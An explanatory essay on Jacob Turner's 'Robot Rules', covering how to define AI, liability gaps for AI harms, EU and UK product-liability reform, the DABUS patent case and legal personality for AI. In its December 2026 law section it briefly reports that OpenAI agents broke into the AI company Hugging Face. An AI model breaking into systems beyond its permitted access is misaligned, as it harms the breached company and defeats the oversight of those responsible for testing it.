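# Jacob Turner's "Robot Rules" and his proposals for regulating artificial intelligence

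## Who is Jacob Turner, and why does he say AI needs its own laws?

Jacob Turner is an English barrister who practises in commercial disputes, public international law and the law of artificial intelligence (AI). In his book *Robot Rules: Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Palgrave Macmillan, 2018), he argues that AI differs from every earlier technology because it makes its own choices, which its builders may neither control nor foresee. He concludes that governments should write rules for AI instead of leaving judges to adapt existing ones.

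Jacob Turner took law degrees at Oxford and Harvard, worked at the law firm Cleary Gottlieb and, in 2015 and 2016, served as judicial assistant to Lord Mance of the UK Supreme Court. Turner (2019) recalls in *Robot Rules* that the book began as a speech. Mance had to address a conference on the "Future of Law" in 2016, and the two of them chose AI regulation as the topic. Over the next two years, the ten-minute speech grew into a book of several hundred pages. In October 2018 Turner joined Fountain Court Chambers, a group of barristers in London. His profile there, Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner*, lists AI work that includes advising part of the UK Government, helping a Middle Eastern country draft AI regulations, training judges in two countries, and appearing in the Supreme Court in a case about patents for inventions devised by AI. According to the profile, two senior judges, Lord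 Hodge and Lord Sales, have cited *Robot Rules* in speeches.

### Persons, agents and liability

Turner's argument depends on the concept of a legal person, which is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties in its own name. Humans are legal persons, and so are companies, which can own a warehouse or bring a lawsuit. Turner describes this status as a fiction that a society uses for its own ends, so a legal person needs neither a body nor a mind.

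A legal agent here is an entity that can adjust its own conduct in response to legal rules, though lawyers more often use "agent" for someone who acts on another's behalf, as an estate agent does. An entity can be a legal person without being a legal agent. A newborn baby can inherit a house, but the threat of a fine won't change what the baby does. A company can also own a house, but it can act only through humans, as the former Supreme Court president Lord Neuberger points out in his foreword to the book.

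Liability means being legally responsible, usually by having to pay compensation for harm. After an accident, a court typically looks for a person whose action or failure to act caused the injury, then asks whether the law requires that person to pay.

Turner groups the problems that AI raises under responsibility, rights and ethics. Responsibility concerns who is liable when AI causes harm and who owns what it creates. Rights concerns whether there are moral or practical grounds for protecting AI systems or making them legal persons. Ethics concerns how AI should make important choices and whether there are decisions it should never make. He leaves aside data privacy, job losses and predictions of an AI apocalypse or utopia. He considers these important, but his stated aim is to work out how humans and AI can coexist.

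### Why the law needs a definition, and why Turner rejects the usual ones

Turner thinks anyone regulating AI has to define the term specifically and in advance, although computer scientists have managed for decades without an agreed definition. A Stanford University panel that he quotes even suggested that the vagueness had helped the field to grow. Turner relies on the American legal theorist Lon Fuller, who set out eight formal requirements for a system of law, including that lawmakers publish their rules and that people can understand them. A company can't choose to comply with a statute if it can't tell whether the statute covers its product.

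Many existing definitions of AI compare machines with humans. The best known is Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a computer tries to pass as a person in a typed conversation. Turner objects that the test measures only skill at impersonation, and notes that programmers have done well in such contests by adding spelling errors and evasive jokes. Other definitions describe AI as technology that performs tasks for which a human would need intelligence. These are circular because they don't explain "intelligence".

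Turner uses a Nevada law to illustrate the problem with defining AI by comparison with humans. In 2011 the state's legislators, writing rules for self-driving cars, defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to enable a machine "to duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Turner considers this both too wide and too narrow. Humans get bored and forget to indicate, but copying these failings would not make a machine more intelligent. Automatic headlights would arguably also meet the definition, since they turn on at dusk as a driver would turn them on, although they are little more than a light sensor and a simple circuit. The definition is too narrow because a system may be highly capable without mimicking anybody. Turner's notes refer here to AlphaZero, a program whose style of chess one journalist called "alien". Nevada repealed the definition in 2013.

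### Turner's definition, word by word

In *Robot Rules Review*, Dent-Spargo (2019) gives Turner's full replacement definition of AI as "the ability of a non-natural entity to make choices by an evaluative process". Turner offers this definition for regulators, not as a universal one.

The word "ability" refers to what a system can do. Turner does not require it to have consciousness, emotion or imagination. He suggests that a system without empathy may be more dangerous than a human in the same job, and he sees this as a reason to regulate it. "Non-natural" excludes people and animals. The "entity" is the whole system, which does not need a physical body.

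Turner uses the term "choices" broadly. He illustrates it with the engineering body SAE International's scale for automated driving, which runs from level 0 (the human does everything) to level 5 (the car can do everything a human driver could). Turner thinks AI might be present even at level 1, where the car handles either steering or speed and the human does the rest. A system that only advises the driver can also count. He adds that the more room there is for human oversight, the less need there is for a separate legal regime.

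Turner's definition of AI depends mainly on the phrase "evaluative process". He draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished rules from principles. A rule either applies or doesn't, so if the law demands three witnesses to a will, a will with two is invalid. A principle, such as the idea that nobody should profit from their own wrong, has a weight, and a weightier consideration can override it. Turner applies this distinction to software. A decision tree follows fixed "if this, then that" branches. A neural network passes its input through many connections whose strengths were set during training, and its output depends on how they combine. If a system contains both, Turner's test is whether the neural network, or some other evaluative process, has a determinative effect on the choice.

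The light sensor fails this test because it has only one input and one threshold, so there is nothing to weigh. Turner also treats it as a non-AI feature.

Chess programs are harder to classify because they work in different ways. According to Law & Liberty's *The Chess God and Its Implications for Our Legal and Political Future*, earlier programs depended on human evaluations of positions or records of human games. AlphaZero received only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network largely determines which move it plays, so it meets Turner's definition of AI. Turner's notes place older, hand-written programs closer to the decision tree, which suggests that he would exclude many of them, but his wording does not obviously do so. A program that weighs a lost pawn against a safer king is evaluating something, even if a programmer chose the numbers. On a plain reading,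 which Turner does not endorse, the definition covers the older chess programs too.

Language-model agents use a model trained on text to decide what to do next, such as searching the web, running code or sending an email. They became common only after Turner wrote, so applying his test to them means extending it. They seem to pass easily, because a neural network chooses among the possible actions. A fixed filter that blocks certain outputs would not change this unless it left the network with nothing to decide. But a neural network that sorts spam passes just as easily, and a driver-assistance feature might too, because the definition depends on how a system decides, not on how independent it is or how much harm it could do.

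### Why Turner thinks AI is legally new

Turner's novelty argument starts from the observation that laws have, until now, had only one subject, humans. Companies are a partial exception, but people always act for them. Lawyers have therefore been able to assume that only humans can respond to legal rules, and that a harmful event can be traced to some human choice. If a brick falls on a pedestrian, for example, someone laid it badly or failed to inspect the wall.

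Turner then argues that AI breaks the pattern in two ways. The first is that AI systems make choices with moral consequences. In an interview with The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, he described an emergency-ward robot deciding which patient to treat first. He also discussed a driverless car that must either hit a child or swerve into a barrier and perhaps kill its passenger. Engineers have built dangerous machines for centuries, but a person normally made such decisions, either at the time or beforehand.

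The other is that AI can develop independently of its makers. Michael Cross, who reviewed the book for the Law Gazette, contrasts a bicycle, which will not redesign itself to go faster, with a machine-learning program, which can teach itself to play better chess. Chesterman, in *We, the Robots?*, describes machine learning as a computer's ability to improve its performance without specific programming. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that started with only the rules. Turner reports that within hours it could beat an earlier version, which had learned partly from human play, by 100 games to nil. He also cites research in which AI systems designed other AI systems, which puts the original programmer further from the result.

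His favourite illustration is DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Why we need robot rules* describes one of its moves, which baffled observers and even the programmers but turned out hours later to be the winning one. Turner says commentators called it "God's Touch", though that name more commonly refers to a move Lee played later in the match.

Turner reasons that if a system can surprise its makers in this way, it is difficult to hold them responsible for everything it does. He compares designers to parents, whose children at some point become responsible for themselves. In the book's third chapter, *Responsibility for AI*, he finds that this creates difficulties in applying each existing set of liability rules.

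The Go example does not fully support Turner's argument. DeepMind's engineers did not foresee the move, but they knew that the program would try to win at Go, and nothing it did on the board could injure anyone. In deciding whether someone was careless, English courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and do not require the defendant to have foreseen exactly how it would happen. The maker of a delivery robot may not know which corner the robot will cut but still know that it could run into people. Cases in which the kind of harm itself comes as a surprise would support Turner's argument better.

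### The case for adapting old law

Sceptics had raised a similar doubt about the internet. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on cyberspace that its subject made no more sense than "the law of the horse". Many court cases involve horses, including disputes over sales, races and injuries from kicks, but a lawyer who knows contract and injury law can handle them all. Lawrence Lessig's reply, *The Law of the Horse*, quotes Easterbrook's view that the best way to learn the law of a specialised field "is to study general rules". Lessig thought the concern was fair, but answered that cyberspace could teach lawyers something general, because software constrains what people do much as law does. Turner similarly argues that AI deserves separate treatment because it exposes assumptions about agency and causation found throughout the law.

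Some scholars still doubt that AI needs its own laws. Bryson (2019), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that AI alters nearly every other aspect of human social behaviour but maintains that it does not change the roots of law, which lie in persuading humans to behave well. Bryson adds that AI may make responsibility easier to trace, which is nearly the opposite of Turner's worry. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, review existing doctrines that assign responsibility. An employer answers for an employee, a company for the people who run it, and a trader for contracts that its software makes. Courts have always inferred or imputed intent without direct access to anyone's thoughts, so on this account they can attribute an AI system's conduct to an identifiable human or company without first deciding what the system is.

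Nevada's revision of its law also supports the sceptics, although Turner uses the statute for a different purpose. After dropping the 2011 definition of AI, legislators defined "autonomous technology" instead of trying to define AI better, and that was enough for regulating cars. The new term covered equipment that can drive a vehicle without a human actively controlling or monitoring it, and expressly excluded ordinary driver assistance.

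Dent-Spargo finds Turner's case for novelty convincing but complains that the book gives the gradual approach too little room, offering no further arguments for it after an initial discussion and rebuttal. The complaint is fair, because some of Turner's conclusions would hold even if AI differed from older technology only in degree. Turner argues, for instance, that test cases are rarely the best way to make policy on hard ethical questions, and that law made this way may be haphazard and contradictory. This argument about courts would apply to any technology that spreads quickly. Lawmakers have also responded to technology that makes no choices, as when Parliament legislated for locomotives on the roads in the 1860s. In their introduction to a volume on AI and private law, Lim and Morgan observe that the steam engine and the motor car led to major legal change, though they too think that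 AI's challenges appear unique.

Turner's larger claim is that AI unsettles the concepts of agency and causation themselves, which requires AI to differ in kind from what the law already handles. Independence and unpredictability are not enough, because dogs have both and the law simply holds their keepers responsible. But a dog cannot take account of a legal rule. AlphaGo could not do so either, and Turner conceded to The JC that AI at the time was still "heavily dependent on human input", so in 2018 this part of his case was largely a forecast. It looks stronger now, because a language-model agent can read a written prohibition and change its plan accordingly, though whether it does so reliably enough to count as a legal agent has to be established system by system.

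Turner places today's specialised systems and a future human-level AI on a continuum. His comparison with children suggests how the law could still draw a line between them. Children mature gradually, but legislators fix an age at which they become criminally responsible. Lawmakers who followed that model for AI would have to choose a threshold, and Turner's definition, which may already cover a car that only helps with the steering, does not provide one.

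## Who is responsible when an AI system causes harm or creates something?

When a human driver injures a pedestrian, it is usually clear under English law whom to sue. Turner argues that the law has no framework for identifying that person when an AI system made the decision that caused the harm. The programmer, the owner or the operator might be responsible, or several of them, or none. If none of them is, there is a liability gap, meaning that existing law makes no person clearly answerable for the harm.

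A hypothetical accident can test this claim. A car drives itself through an English town with its owner behind the wheel, under no duty to watch the road. A pedestrian is pushing a bicycle hung with shopping bags. The car's software fails to recognise the odd outline as a person, so the car brakes too late and hits her. The manufacturer had updated the car's software a month earlier, and a garage had recently replaced one of its cameras. The pedestrian's losses total £500,000.

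### Negligence and the "reasonable computer"

To hold a defendant liable in negligence, the pedestrian must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable kind of injury. Her claim against the owner is weak because he was allowed to look away, but she has a stronger claim against the garage if it fitted the camera crookedly.

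Her case against the manufacturer is harder. A collision is a foreseeable kind of harm even when its cause is odd, but the odd cause matters when the court asks what the engineers should have done differently. Courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the cost of preventing it. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), which Turner's notes cite, a cricket ball struck a woman outside the ground, and the club was not liable because the chance of such an injury was so small. Engineers who tested thoroughly and never met this error could make a similar argument. Turner adds that users increasingly shape AI systems themselves, much as they would train a dog, which makes it harder to say who was at fault.

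Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, proposed judging the machine's conduct instead. In "The Reasonable Computer", which Turner discusses, Abbott worried that strict liability discourages companies from replacing dangerous human drivers with safer machines. He therefore proposed that a supplier that could show its system was safer than a reasonable person should be liable only in negligence. The court would examine what the computer did, not how engineers designed it. If a reasonable driver would have stopped in time, the supplier would pay. Once such machines became common, courts would compare them with a reasonable computer, perhaps one typical of the industry, and would eventually hold human drivers to that standard too. JURIST's *A Review of "The Reasonable Robot"* (2020) describes Abbott's later book as extending this approach into a general principle of legal neutrality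 that also covers tax, crime and intellectual property.

Turner notes that the scheme could not work until standards bodies had agreed on what to expect of such systems. Agreement may be difficult because, while people have broadly similar eyesight and reaction times, one car may use laser sensors and another only cameras. The choice of which system to compare the car with could therefore decide the case. Machines may also make mistakes that people don't. If every car on the market would have misidentified the bicycle, the pedestrian could lose under the reasonable-computer test even though any attentive human would have braked.

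### Product liability and software that changes after sale

Under product liability law, the pedestrian does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, which the UK implemented in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, requires her to show that the car was defective and that the defect injured her. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. If she proves her case, the producer must compensate her. Producers include the manufacturer of the finished car, the maker of a faulty component and any company that presents itself as the producer by putting its name on the product.

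Proving a defect can still be difficult. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, reports on its project page *Product liability* that it is unclear how courts should assess safety, and that evidence is a significant obstacle in complex technical cases. Neural networks make a defect even harder to prove, because there may be no faulty line of code for an expert to point to.

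The 1985 rules also focus on when the producer put the product into circulation. The producer has a defence if the defect probably did not exist then, or if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed it. A product is also not defective merely because a better one later goes on sale. Turner accepts that this last rule may have suited traditional industrial goods, but he thinks it suits software badly because users expect constant patches and fixes. He thinks it fits even worse when a program learns over time. Here the manufacturer could argue that the car was safe when it left the factory and that last month's update introduced the fault. The pedestrian might reply that the update was itself a defective product, but it was doubtful whether the 1985 rules covered downloads.

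### Vicarious liability and contract

An employer can be liable for a wrong that an employee commits in close connection with the job, even if the employee's behaviour was unexpected. Turner's notes cite a 2016 Supreme Court case in which a supermarket was held liable for a petrol-station attendant's assault on a customer. If a taxi company had been running the car, the pedestrian might want to treat the car as the company's employee. But the doctrine requires a wrongdoer, and a car that is not a legal person cannot commit a wrong. A legislature could make the company liable without making the car a legal person. Turner's notes refer to the Roman law of slavery, under which an owner could be liable for the wrongs of a slave who had no legal personality.

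Turner finds a tension in all these areas of law over whether to treat AI as an object or a subject. Product liability treats the car as a thing, while vicarious liability would treat it more like a worker. The French Civil Code provides for both, since it makes people responsible for those in their charge and for things in their custody.

In contract law, a claimant must prove an agreement and a breach, and the party that broke the agreement pays. The parties can decide in advance who bears the risk of surprises, so an AI system's unpredictability need not be a problem. But the pedestrian had no agreement with anyone. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept all liability for its cars in autonomous mode, and English courts have occasionally enforced promises to the public. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co*, Mrs Carlill used an advertised flu remedy, still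 caught flu, and recovered the promised reward. She had acted on the advertisement, though, whereas the pedestrian did nothing in response to Volvo's statement.

Companies that do have contracts may also use them to move liability onto weaker parties. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that deploy their systems, and that these deployers are often less able to spot or prevent the harm.

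### Insurance, and Turner's objection to it

Ordinary liability insurance pays only if the policyholder is liable, so by itself it does not help victims when nobody is. Parliament changed this for self-driving vehicles with the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured vehicle to which the Act applies causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is directly liable to the victim. The victim need not prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective, and Turner points out that the insurer cannot avoid liability by blaming the car.

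Suppose the pedestrian stepped out without looking, and a court finds her 20% to blame. The insurer pays her £400,000 of her £500,000 loss. It can then claim against anyone else liable to her. If a court held the manufacturer three-quarters responsible for that sum and the garage one-quarter, the manufacturer would bear £300,000 and the garage £100,000. If the insurer could not prove that either was liable, it would bear the whole £400,000 and presumably recoup it through premiums.

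Turner objects that the Act leaves the tricky issues of responsibility "not solved, just kicked down the road". When the insurer sues, it has to prove that the garage was careless or the update defective, which the pedestrian didn't have to do. This is true, but the postponement helps injured people a good deal, because an insurer can afford experts and wait years for judgment, and they often can't. The objection is stronger as a point about incentives. If insurers regularly fail to recover from manufacturers, motorists will pay for the manufacturers' mistakes and the manufacturers will have less reason to correct them.

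The scheme also covers only vehicles. In 1996, the American lawyer Curtis Karnow had suggested insuring AI systems more generally, on the assumption that more intelligent systems would carry more risk. Turner doubts this assumption. He thinks risk depends more on how much responsibility people give a system, and that a more intelligent one may well be safer.

### No-fault compensation and criminal law

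New Zealand goes further than the 2018 Act by compensating people for accidental injuries regardless of who caused them. The pedestrian would only have to show that she had suffered an injury the scheme covers, so the car's unpredictability would not affect her claim. A public fund, financed partly by levies, would pay her, and in return she would generally lose the right to sue.

The usual objection to no-fault compensation is that companies that never face claims have less reason to be careful. Turner's notes cite Donald Harris, who supported no-fault compensation for personal injuries and conceded that the evidence on whether damages deter carelessness was inconclusive. This weakens the objection, although a compensation fund still has to decide how much to charge the makers of risky products.

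Criminal law is the least useful to the pedestrian, since its main purpose is to punish rather than compensate. For most serious offences, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone committed a prohibited act with a guilty state of mind. Somebody who deliberately programmed a car to run a person over would be easy to convict, because the law would treat the car as an innocent instrument. Turner follows a scheme by the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy in which courts could also convict a person when the crime was a natural and probable consequence of using the AI, or convict the AI itself. Neither option fits an accident that careful engineers did not expect. The philosopher John Danaher, whom Turner also cites, calls the result a "retribution gap", in which people want someone punished but nobody deserves it.

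### The law in December 2026

The EU has answered several of Turner's complaints about product liability. Its revised Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI and updates, as a product. Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, for as long as it controls the software. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. EU lawmakers thus treated unpredictability, which Turner saw as an obstacle to holding makers responsible, as a risk that makers take on when they sell such a product.

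The new rules also make a defect easier to prove. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains that courts will presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, the product breaches mandatory safety requirements or an obvious malfunction caused the damage. They can also presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, which may be more useful in a case about a neural network.

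The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, and many will be late. With fewer than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft legislation. On 4 December, Januschewsky found that Austria still had no government bill before parliament. The delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

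Some gaps will remain even when every state has acted. Manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available, although member states may restrict this defence and Finland excludes it. The Directive also does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries, but not for money the agent loses.

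The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates companies and does not create a general right to compensation. The debate followed an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who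 is responsible during testing, before a system goes on sale. The new Directive probably does not cover models before they are placed on the market or put into service.

The 1987 Act still applies in Great Britain, although CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must implement the new EU rules. The Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. It provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products, to clarify who is liable after a substantial modification, and to let courts presume a defect where proof is exceptionally difficult. APIL, which represents injury lawyers, has asked whether an update after sale could change an AI product so much that the original producer is no longer liable. The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate.

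For vehicles, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does more than the 2018 Act to identify a responsible company. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" that answers to regulators for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and a company that misleads regulators about safety can commit a crime. The Act requires safety principles under which these vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard resembles Abbott's comparison, but officials will use it to approve vehicles, not to decide compensation claims. As of June 2025, the Department for Transport planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Even then, the 2018 Act will govern the pedestrian's claim, and the insurer will still have to work out whom to sue.

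Outside road traffic, English lawyers disagree about how large the gap is. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on unintentional harm caused by AI. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks the common law is flexible enough to cope, with judges extending existing doctrines by analogy. The statement is not binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes. Two months later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the law was patchy and that some people harmed by AI would be unable to get redress. Both could be right, because a judge may be able to find an answer in existing law, but only for someone who can afford to bring the case and find out how the system worked.

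### Who owns what AI creates?

When AI produces something valuable, people have a reason to claim responsibility for it. Turner mentions an AI-generated painting that Christie's sold in 2018 for more than $430,000, and says it is unclear in most legal systems who is responsible for such creations. UK copyright law was an exception. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work was the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating it. The Patents Act 1977 had no equivalent rule for inventions.

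Stephen Thaler tested the position in autumn 2018 with two UK patent applications, for a food or drink container and a light beacon. He stated that a machine called DABUS had devised both on its own, and he claimed the right to the patents because he owned the machine. The Patent Office treated the applications as withdrawn because Thaler had not named a person as inventor. The High Court and two of the three Court of Appeal judges agreed. The dissenting judge, Lord Justice Birss, thought it was enough that Thaler had honestly said who or what he believed the inventor was. Turner appeared for Thaler in the Supreme Court, with Abbott and the patent attorney Robert Jehan.

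The court unanimously dismissed Thaler's appeal in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). Lord Kitchin held that an inventor under the 1977 Act must be a natural person. The Act also allows a patent to be granted only to the inventor or to someone, such as an employer, who derives the right through the inventor. DABUS was not a person, so there was no inventor through whom Thaler could claim.

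Thaler's lawyers had also relied on the doctrine of accession, under which a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. They argued that the owner of DABUS likewise owned whatever it invented. Kitchin rejected this argument because the doctrine concerns physical property that produces other physical property, whereas these inventions were ideas for new devices and methods.

The decision is narrow. Nobody investigated whether DABUS had really devised anything by itself, because the Patent Office had to accept Thaler's account of the facts. Kitchin added that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. Applicants who rely heavily on AI therefore have a reason to describe it as a tool, however much of the work it did. The court expressly left aside whether advances that AI makes autonomously should be patentable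 and whether the law should expand the meaning of "inventor". Kitchin agreed with a Court of Appeal judge that Parliament would have to amend the Act to make such patents available.

Barristers present their clients' cases, so the arguments for Thaler are not evidence of what Turner believes. Thaler's team argued that the 1977 Act already gave the owner of a machine the right to patent its inventions, whereas Turner's own article had said that most legal systems provided no answer. On the facts that the Supreme Court assumed, nobody was entitled to patent what DABUS had devised.

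## Should AI systems have rights or legal personality?

If a legislature made AI systems legal persons, a system could own what it created and pay for the harm it caused. Turner treats whether to do this as a practical question, separate from the moral question of whether an AI system could deserve protection for its own sake, because answering one does not settle the other. English law, for example, protects dogs from cruelty but does not let them own anything, and a company can own a factory although nobody thinks that companies feel pain.

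### Moral arguments for protecting AI

The Sentience Institute's *The moral consideration of artificial entities appendix*, a survey of writing on the subject, lists four reasons Turner gives for considering robot rights. Robots might be conscious and able to suffer. They might appear conscious, so that people feel compassion for them. They might be valuable to humans. Finally, humans and AI might become combined.

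The argument from pain starts from the view, which most people accept, that it is wrong to make animals suffer needlessly. If a machine could suffer, the same would apply to it, even though it is made of silicon. It is hard to find out whether a machine can suffer, because a language model trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, maintains that no AI system has yet shown evidence of consciousness. Other writers in the Sentience Institute's survey are less sure. Vize recommends agnosticism because the usual ways of detecting consciousness are unreliable for machines, and Tomasik gives even present-day learning programs a very small ethical weight.

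Compassion does not depend on solving this problem, because it concerns how people react. Suzuki and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 15 adults looking at pictures of human and robot hands, some of which were being cut by a knife. Empathy for the robot hands was weaker at first, but the later stages of the response were similar for both. Such reactions could justify a law against tormenting lifelike robots even if the robots felt nothing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) thought that legislators would probably pass such laws eventually, and that public feeling would decide which machines they covered.

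The value of AI systems to humanity is a weaker argument for giving them rights. Because people value historic buildings, legislators restrict what owners may do to them, but the buildings hold no rights. A valuable AI system could be protected in the same way.

The fourth argument concerns people augmented by AI. According to the Law Gazette, Turner asks when, if ever, such a person might lose their special status. Nobody loses any rights by having a hearing implant, and if surgeons gradually replaced a patient's brain with electronics, it would be hard to say which operation ended the patient's personhood. Warwick, a researcher who has grown neural tissue to control robots, raises the same puzzle about machines with human parts when he asks whether a robot with 100 billion human neurons should have human rights. These cases undermine the idea that biology alone determines who counts as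 a person, but they do little to support rights for ordinary software, which has no human part.

Turner's main historical comparison is with animals. In *Animals have legal rights, so why not AI?*, he recalls that MPs at first laughed at a proposal to protect animals, and that one opponent worried about people being punished for boiling lobsters. Parliament nevertheless passed the Ill-Treatment of Cattle Act in 1822. The episode shows that an idea can sound absurd and later become ordinary law. It is weaker support for the claim that AI will follow, because there was already good evidence that cattle suffer, since they flinch and cry out and their bodies resemble ours.

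Animals have also gained protection without becoming legal persons. Chesterman describes a New York case in which campaigners sought the release of captive chimpanzees. The court did not dispute the animals' advanced cognitive abilities, but refused because they could not bear legal duties, although Chesterman points out that babies can't either.

When Turner summarises his chapter on legal personality, he refers to AI's moral rights, "if any", which leaves open whether AI has them.

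### Personality as an adjustable bundle

Turner is similarly cautious about legal personality. He calls it "one solution" to the problem of responsibility and does not demand that governments adopt it. He claims that it is legally possible and might be useful, either for practical reasons or to support moral rights if AI turns out to have them.

AI systems could be given legal personality because it is, in Turner's view, a useful fiction, and the law can rely heavily on such fictions. Turner quotes the Supreme Court judge Lord Sumption, who called the separate personality of companies "the whole foundation of English company and insolvency law". Legislators can also choose which rights and duties a legal person has. Companies cannot vote or marry, for example, so making an AI system a legal person would not require anyone to treat it as a human.

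If legislators did grant an AI system legal personality, Turner thinks it should be able to hold rights, obligations and assets, and that there should be a verifiable way of identifying or registering it. A person injured by the system could not sue it unless it had obligations, and could not collect damages if it had no assets. Without a way to identify the system, the injured person might not know which one to sue. In his article on animals and AI, Turner adds that an AI legal person should still have human owners and directors, as companies do.

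### The practical case

The most obvious practical reason to give AI systems legal personality is to fill the liability gap, since the system itself could be the defendant. In his foreword to Turner's book, Lord Neuberger wrote that the idea had "real logical attraction". He reasoned that an AI system, unlike a company, will be able to act on its own initiative, so in one respect it has the better claim to be a person. He also saw that people find AI personality more threatening than corporate personality because there are always humans behind a company.

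Turner also argues that legal personality for AI could encourage innovation. Investors in a limited company normally risk only the money they put in, which makes them more willing to back uncertain projects. If an AI system were a separate legal person, its developers might likewise be able to cap their losses.

Legal personality could also settle who owns what AI creates, since the system could hold the rights itself and its human owners could benefit through it. This would require a further change to British patent law, because the Supreme Court held in Thaler's case that an inventor must be a natural person, and an AI with legal personality, like a company, would not be one. A machine also does not need the prospect of a patent to make it work, so patents would have to motivate the people who build or own it.

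Finally, Turner considers giving AI "skin in the game", meaning something of its own to lose. A fine deters a human trader because the trader wants to keep the money. A fine would deter an AI system only if the system's objectives gave weight to its bank balance, as Chesterman observes. Engineers might build a system that way, but they could also program it to avoid the harm directly.

### What happens when the money runs out

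Suppose a logistics firm registers the system that runs its warehouse robots as a legal person and gives it £1 million. The system stores batteries too close to a heater, causing a fire that does £3 million of damage to three neighbouring businesses, which lose £1.5 million, £900,000 and £600,000. If they share the £1 million in proportion to their losses, they receive £500,000, £300,000 and £200,000. The remaining £2 million is unpaid, and the system has no money left for later claims.

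The neighbours are £1 million better off with AI personality if nobody would otherwise have been liable, but £2 million worse off if the logistics firm would have been liable and could have paid. The value of the scheme therefore depends on how often liability gaps occur, and Chesterman thinks writers often overstate them.

A legislature could avoid making the neighbours worse off by keeping the firm's existing liability and adding the fund to it. But the firm would then get much less of the protection from risk that was supposed to encourage innovation. Two of Turner's practical reasons conflict here, and lawmakers would have to decide which mattered more.

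Regulators could also require a larger fund. Turner cites Basel III, the international standards under which banks hold capital against their risks, and regulators could set a similar minimum for AI systems. Compulsory insurance is another option. Either would help the neighbours even if the system were not a legal person. Chesterman remarks that if a central fund paid the damages, personality would be "a mere formality".

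### How an AI system could become a legal person

The most direct way to give AI systems legal personality is a new statute. Parliament could create a category of AI persons and list their rights and duties, much as New Zealand's legislature did when it made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017.

Existing company law may also let software control a legal person without becoming one. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argues that in some US states a human could found a limited liability company, arrange for software to control it, and then resign, leaving a company with no human members. Chesterman thinks this requires "a somewhat tortured interpretation" of the law. A Hong Kong investment firm announced in 2014 that it had appointed a program called VITAL as a director, but its managing partner later conceded that the firm merely treated the program as an observer.

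The last route is for a court to recognise a legal person created under foreign law. Turner cites *Bumper Development* (1991), in which the English Court of Appeal allowed a ruined Hindu temple to claim a bronze statue because Indian law treated the temple as a legal person. A court might reason similarly about an AI system that had gained legal personality abroad.

Turner predicts that a single country could begin a "domino effect" by granting AI systems legal personality, partly because other countries might have to recognise that status. If a small jurisdiction that can legislate quickly did this, perhaps Singapore, Malta or the British Virgin Islands, others would probably follow to avoid losing a competitive advantage. He adds that EU countries must already recognise companies registered in other member states. Of his three candidates, though, only Malta belongs to the EU, and a court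 would first have to decide whether a registered AI system counted as a company.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that, as of November 2025, AI systems were treated as objects in every jurisdiction that had ruled on the matter. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that a humanoid robot called Sophia was a citizen, but Chesterman dismisses this as a gimmick and describes Sophia as essentially a chatbot with a face.

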